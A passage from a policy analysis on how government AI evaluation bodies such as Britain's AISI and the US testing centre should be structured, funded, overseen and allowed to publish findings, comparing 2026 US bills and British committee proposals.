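The British bodies closed more often. Greasley and Hanretty counted 420 closures in 5,713 agency-years, or 7.4% a year, which gives a 47% chance of surviving ten years. A change of government would leave that chance about the same. The British and American rates are not directly comparable, partly because almost half of the British sample were advisory bodies, which Lewis left out.

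### What counts as closure

These percentages also depend on what each researcher counted as the end of an agency. Lewis counted an agency as closed if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. The US Digital Service would probably count as closed in January 2025, although it continued under a new name with some of its staff. The American centre for testing AI models would count as a survivor, because it has changed its name twice but stayed in the same laboratory with much the same work. Hungary's Fiscal Council would also count as a survivor because it kept its name, even though it lost its economists.

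Greasley and Hanretty used a broader definition of termination that included mergers and replacements. They reasoned that a public body's reputation is tied to that organisation and its record, so a successor has to earn trust again even if its duties are the same.

Even a broad definition misses some important losses. Britain created the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after food scares damaged public confidence in the ministry responsible for both promoting farming and keeping food safe. The new agency showed its independence early by declining to support ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food. In 2010 a new government reportedly considered abolishing it, but kept it and returned to departments led by ministers its work on labelling and on checking that food was what sellers said it was. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit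 Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

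## Which controls an AI evaluation body can drop and which it should keep

Britain's food agency stayed open but lost part of its job, so an evaluation body needs both protection from closure and a sensible choice of controls. Approval in advance is worth the delay when a mistake would be hard to undo or would leave no trace. Otherwise, a check afterwards can work nearly as well with less delay. For example, an auditor can discover a year later that the body overpaid for computers, but nobody will discover that staff quietly dropped a test unless someone had to record the decision.

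### What legislators have proposed

Three American proposals from 2026 would establish the US centre in law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is a replacement text for the AI Security and Innovation Act. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a much broader discussion draft that also covers jobs, education and state AI laws. In the Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (Young and Cantwell, 2026) concentrates on voluntary standards and research. None of the three has become law, so the centre still has no statute. Any that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

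| | House AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | Senate Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the text | Committee replacement text, 22 June | Discussion draft, 2 June | Sponsors' text, without a number |
| How the centre gets information | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary, plus reports from licensed private auditors | Voluntary |
| Publishing results | The director may publish evaluations | The director publishes combined audit findings, with redactions | The director may release combined, anonymised information |
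| Companies' confidential information | Public only with the company's consent | Public only with the company's consent | Open only to the company and the centre |
| Money | $20 million a year for 2027–32 | $100 million a year for 2027–29, plus fees | No sum in the section on the centre |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years | None in the section on the centre |

The House and Senate bills give the centre no new enforcement powers. Under the Great American draft, the centre would license private auditors to check AI companies and refer problems to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for some violations.

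Britain has no bill to compare with these. In its November 2026 report, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British law, including access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports, a power to halt deployment and protection for whistleblowers. It made recommendations on each and suggested that Britain might need five approaches at once, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Ministers do not have to accept a committee's recommendations, but they normally reply within two months.

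### Hiring, pay and computing power

An evaluation body can relax controls on hiring and salaries more safely than most other controls. The evidence for this is only moderate, because AISI and Peru's tax agency both had other advantages when they raised pay.

Opponents of special pay would answer that officials will be tempted to give well-paid posts to their friends, and Uganda's experience supports them. The body should therefore keep open competition on merit and drop only the separate approval of each salary and appointment. In exchange, it could publish a register of specialist posts, with the pay, the number of applicants and the reason for any exception. An outside auditor could examine a sample every year. An appointment made through favouritism might do some harm before anyone noticed, but the body could still correct it.

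The House bill would instead cap the number of hires, letting the commerce secretary take on up to 15 technical experts outside the usual rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. That limits the scope for favouritism, but 15 is few compared with AISI's more than 100 technical staff. The Great American draft has the same pay ceiling but doesn't cap the number of hires.

Computing power is closer than most of a tester's purchases to the everyday supplies in the Punjab experiment, because suppliers publish prices and an auditor can tell afterwards whether the body overpaid. That experiment is good evidence for dropping approval of each order, but the Hungarian contracts show the risk of dropping competition as well. The body can keep competition without needing approval for each order if suppliers compete once for a standing contract and it then orders under that contract as needed.

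Before renting computing power, an evaluation body should still check whether the supplier competes with the company whose model is being tested. Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also build AI models, so a tester could end up running one company's unreleased model on a competitor's machines, and an audit a year later could not undo a leak.

### The reporting line, the budget and the legal basis

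A short reporting line gets a body quick decisions but also lets one politician steer the body. The evidence for both effects is weak because it comes from case histories, but there are examples from Peru, Uganda and Britain. A government can get quick decisions with less political steering if one named official approves spending and staffing, and nobody outside the body approves its conclusions.

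The House bill and the Great American draft by Obernolte and Trahan would both improve the centre's access to decision-makers without moving it into the White House. Its director would take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convened, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary would write the annual report to Congress under the House bill, while the director would write it under the Great American draft.

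Ministers could reasonably object that they should not learn of an important finding from a newspaper. Giving them two days' notice would address this, since they could prepare a reply but not change the text. The body could also log every outside comment on a draft, so that an auditor could later see who had asked for changes.

Funding for several years at a time would make it harder to punish a body for an awkward finding by withdrawing its money, as Hungary's parliament did, although one dramatic case is weak evidence for a general rule. But guaranteed money can also keep a unit going after it has stopped being effective. The Government Digital Service's budget, for example, nearly doubled just as its authority began to fade. An audit of the body's value for money a year before each funding period ends would give the legislature grounds for renewing or cutting its funding.

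The American texts only authorise the sums they name, so Congress would still have to vote to provide the money. The fees in the Great American draft would be more secure, because the centre could charge large developers and the private auditors it licensed, and spend the proceeds without another vote. Peru's tax agency similarly kept a share of what it collected. Developers would then help to fund a body that assesses their models. But the centre would set the fees by formal rule so that, unlike Gujarat's factories, a company could not stop paying because it disliked a result.

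The strongest case for legislation is for putting an evaluation body's duties into statute, especially the duty to report findings, along with the rules on dismissing the director. The evidence that a statute helps a body survive is mixed, but a duty to report is worth having even if it doesn't help the body last longer, because it changes what the body can do while it exists.

Critics of early legislation point out that laws about AI age quickly. The House Science Committee's text allows for this by giving officials 180 days to define which systems the centre covers and having them update the definition as needed. The Great American draft writes a threshold into the law, so that a model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress will have to amend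 the act to cover them.

Both House texts would also expire. A closing date forces Congress to reconsider the centre, but Congress could then end it by doing nothing. The protection for companies' confidential information is in the same section of law and would apparently expire with it, which might make developers cautious in the final year. A compulsory review after five years, with the body continuing unless legislators voted to close it, would provide the scrutiny without that risk.

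### Access to models

AISI has gained access to many models voluntarily, but not all, which gives moderate support to a legal right of access. This right would help when a developer withholds a model simply because testing is inconvenient, but it would have helped little when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in America.

A public register would cost less and could start without a new law. It could list each developer's new models and show whether testers received them, how many days before release, and with which safeguards switched off. In 2024 a Commons committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, according to Wired-GOV.

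A register works by embarrassing companies, so it is effective only if customers or politicians care. Companies would object to being blamed for decisions their own governments had made, so the register should record the reason for each refusal. Ministers who want investment from these companies may be harder to persuade than the companies themselves.

### Conflicts of interest and outside review

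An evaluation body should keep strict rules on conflicts of interest. They take little time to follow, and the harm they prevent is hard to detect later because readers can't easily tell when a tester has softened a finding. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, and the auditors misreported pollution. That evidence doesn't cover testers who hope for a job at a developer, but their incentive is similar. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, though it did not measure that risk.

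Few people can evaluate AI models, and a long ban on later industry jobs would probably deter engineers from joining. A narrower rule need not deter them if it only requires anyone who starts discussing a job with a developer to declare it that day and stop working on that developer's models. The body could also publish senior staff's interests and later employers so that outsiders can look for patterns.

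The House bill encourages people to move in and out of government, since the annual report must discuss recruiting people from outside government through fellowships and temporary postings. The bill sets no conflict-of-interest rules of its own for these recruits, who would come under general federal ethics law. That law may be adequate if someone enforces it, but auditors who asked for the ethics records of DOGE staff often received nothing.

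An AI evaluation body should add outside review, because AISI investigated its own July 2026 incident and no outsider had a duty to check the result. A reviewer could repeat a sample of tests after each model's release, as engineers did when they rechecked the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

The body would also need to log every test it planned, with a reason for each one it dropped, to expose any tests that staff skipped. Nobody has shown that such a log works, and testers would complain about the paperwork, but an entry should take only minutes. Security officials might worry more about giving a separate team of reviewers access to dangerous results, but those reviewers could hold the same clearances as the staff and work on the body's premises.

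In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. That would add another check on developers but not on AISI.

### Results that would help an attacker

Publication is the most difficult control to settle, because some results are dangerous. Suppose testers find a series of prompts that gets a model to help design a pathogen. Anyone who read the prompts could use them. Customers and other governments need to know that the model's safeguards fail. That fact alone is much less useful to attackers than the prompts, but they would still learn from it that the model is worth trying.

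In software security, researchers who find a flaw often give the company about 90 days to repair it before they publish, and the deadline makes it hard for the company to ignore them. A similar delay would suit a weak safeguard on a model the developer runs on its own servers. It works less well for a model people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall the copies. The delay also needs a fixed end, because officials who can extend it without giving reasons can use it to suppress a finding.

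Summaries can come out sooner, and how useful they are depends on what they leave out. Customers learned far more from the American centre's detailed report on Kimi K3 than from AISI's 2024 report, which named no models.

The Great American draft has a useful rule on redactions, but it applies only to developers. A company that removed part of a safety report would have to describe the kind of material it had removed, justify the removal, and keep the original for at least five years. An evaluation body could follow the same rule, so that an auditor could later check whether the cuts had protected the public or only spared someone embarrassment. Byrne has already complained to Burnham about redactions, saying that Anthropic removed much of the evidence from an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot judge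 them without seeing the missing text.

A legislature can use members who are allowed to see secrets to review findings too dangerous to summarise. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, examines classified material and reports to Parliament. But the prime minister nominates its members and can make it leave sensitive passages out of its reports. The US Congress has intelligence committees too. Members of these committees can press a minister or agency head in private, but few could judge a technical result without expert staff, and they could not tell the public what they had learned.

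Auditors with security clearance have more time and permanent staff. They could count the findings a body has withheld, check whether the reasons for withholding them still apply, and publish the totals without revealing the findings themselves. They would be better at judging whether the body had followed its rules than whether its science was right.

A body could combine these methods by sending the full report on any serious fault to a cleared committee immediately and publishing a summary naming the model within 90 days. The director would have to give the committee written reasons for withholding the summary any longer, and an auditor would publish a yearly count of such cases. No AI evaluation body has tried this, so the case for it rests on experience with software flaws and intelligence agencies.

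Security officials would rightly object that a director might misjudge what helps an attacker, and that a published mistake can't be taken back, so some approval before publication is justified here. The national cybersecurity agency could check each summary, as long as it had a deadline and could object only to dangerous details. The committee could settle disagreements.

The American bills fall well short of this. An earlier version of the House bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have required the centre to publish its standards and guidance. The 22 June version, six days later, dropped that requirement. Both versions made publishing test results optional. The later version requires the centre's publications to follow its parent laboratory's internal review procedures as far as practicable, which might protect their scientific quality from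 political editing, or delay them.

Both House texts and the Great American draft exempt information that companies provide from freedom of information law. They leave unclear whether test results for a company's model count as information the company provided. If they do, the company could veto their publication. The bill by Young and Cantwell goes further, because the company would decide what was confidential, and only the company and the centre could see it. Read literally, the bill would exclude auditors, other security agencies and perhaps committees of Congress. The sponsors may not have intended that, but a company's lawyers could argue for that reading.

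### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

Some people think these difficulties come from separating the testers from anyone with the power to act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated British regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the group's argument that AISI has excellent technical staff but no connection to regulatory action. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinated the many regulators dealing with AI.

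Others want existing regulators to do the job. Harper (2026), a Conservative former minister, told the Lords that he did not support a single AI regulator, and that existing regulators should apply common principles and balance those principles against their duties on growth and innovation. Ministers gave a similar answer when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, according to Parallel Parliament. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* pointed out that many of these regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise.

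The main argument for keeping AISI out of regulation is that developers might otherwise cooperate less. A developer can give testers help that a law could not easily specify, such as a version without safeguards, early warning of a new ability, or an engineer who explains odd behaviour. If a bad result could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers might limit this help to the legal minimum. The House bill addresses this worry by barring any American government, federal or local, from using what a company tells the centre to regulate that company's related activities.

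The Great American draft similarly bars the use of some information against companies, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its plan. The centre is supposed to use auditors' reports to refer companies for enforcement, but a company could argue that the bar covers information in those reports.

Supporters of compulsory powers can reply that companies already withhold things from a body that has no power over them. Developers may also cooperate partly because they expect a law to follow if they refuse. Burnham said people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed. Companies can easily say this before anyone has drafted the rules, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a regulator.

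There is little direct evidence on how much compulsory powers would reduce cooperation, because neither government has given its testers such powers. But a body can have the right to see a model without the power to block it. The Office for Budget Responsibility can demand government information but cannot stop a budget. America's National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after an air crash, but another agency writes the safety rules and punishes airlines. The Commons committee lists access to models and the power to stop deployment as separate gaps. It also insists that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable.

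Separation also removes one reason to play down faults found after a model is approved, because the tester has no approval decision of its own to defend. However, its findings may reach nobody who will act on them. Parliament could reduce that risk by requiring a regulator or minister to respond to each serious finding within a set time and give reasons for any decision to do nothing. On balance, a tester with a legal right of access and a separate enforcer looks better than a single body, though the comparison depends on analogies with other fields. The government's earlier plan for AISI was more cautious. The proposed statutory footing aimed to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

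### A serious fault in a model the government wants released

Suppose testers discover that a new model can take over a water company's control systems with little human help. The developer plans to release the model in ten days. The government wants the release to go ahead because the country's leader is about to announce a large investment by the developer. The testers tell the developer immediately so that it can work on the fault, but they cannot block the release. Who else finds out depends on where the testers work.

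| | Unit of the leader's office | Departmental directorate | Statutory body that must report to the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The leader's closest advisers, within hours | Senior officials, then the minister | The minister and a cleared committee, within two days |
| Who can suppress it | The leader or a trusted adviser | The minister, or an official who delays it | Nobody lawfully, though the director could play it down |
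| Who can ask about it | Legislators, if they have heard of it | Legislators and auditors, but officials answer on the minister's behalf | A committee that already has the report |

The unit in the leader's office has the best chance of a quick solution, because the leader could phone the company's chief executive that afternoon and ask for a delay. But the adviser who receives the finding may also be organising the investment announcement. If that adviser asks the testers to keep their report in draft for a fortnight, few people will know, and a later request for the documents may be refused because they contain confidential advice.

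In a directorate, which is AISI's current position, the finding passes through more hands and probably reaches the national cybersecurity agency. That makes a leak more likely and a secret order to suppress the finding riskier. But a senior official can suppress it without an order by asking for one more round of tests, which sounds responsible, and letting the ten days run out. A British journalist who guessed what to request could wait 20 working days for an answer and then be refused on security grounds. The director could appear before a committee, but would have to speak for the minister.

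The third body's act might require it to report any serious fault to the minister and the committee within two days. Committee members could then ask the minister, before the release, why it should go ahead. The minister might have a good answer, such as that the developer has repaired the fault or that a competitor's model can do the same thing and has been on sale for months. If not, the minister would have to defend the decision to people who have read the evidence.

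This design has weaknesses too. A director who needs the minister's support for the next budget might call the fault moderate to avoid the duty to report it. A log of tests and an outside reviewer could expose that later, but not within ten days. The developer might also withhold its next model unless the law gives the body a right of access.

A statute creates this third design only if it includes the duty to report. Under the House bill, the director could decide not to publish the fault. The only regular report to Congress would be the commerce secretary's annual one, which could come months after the model's release and would not have to mention the fault.
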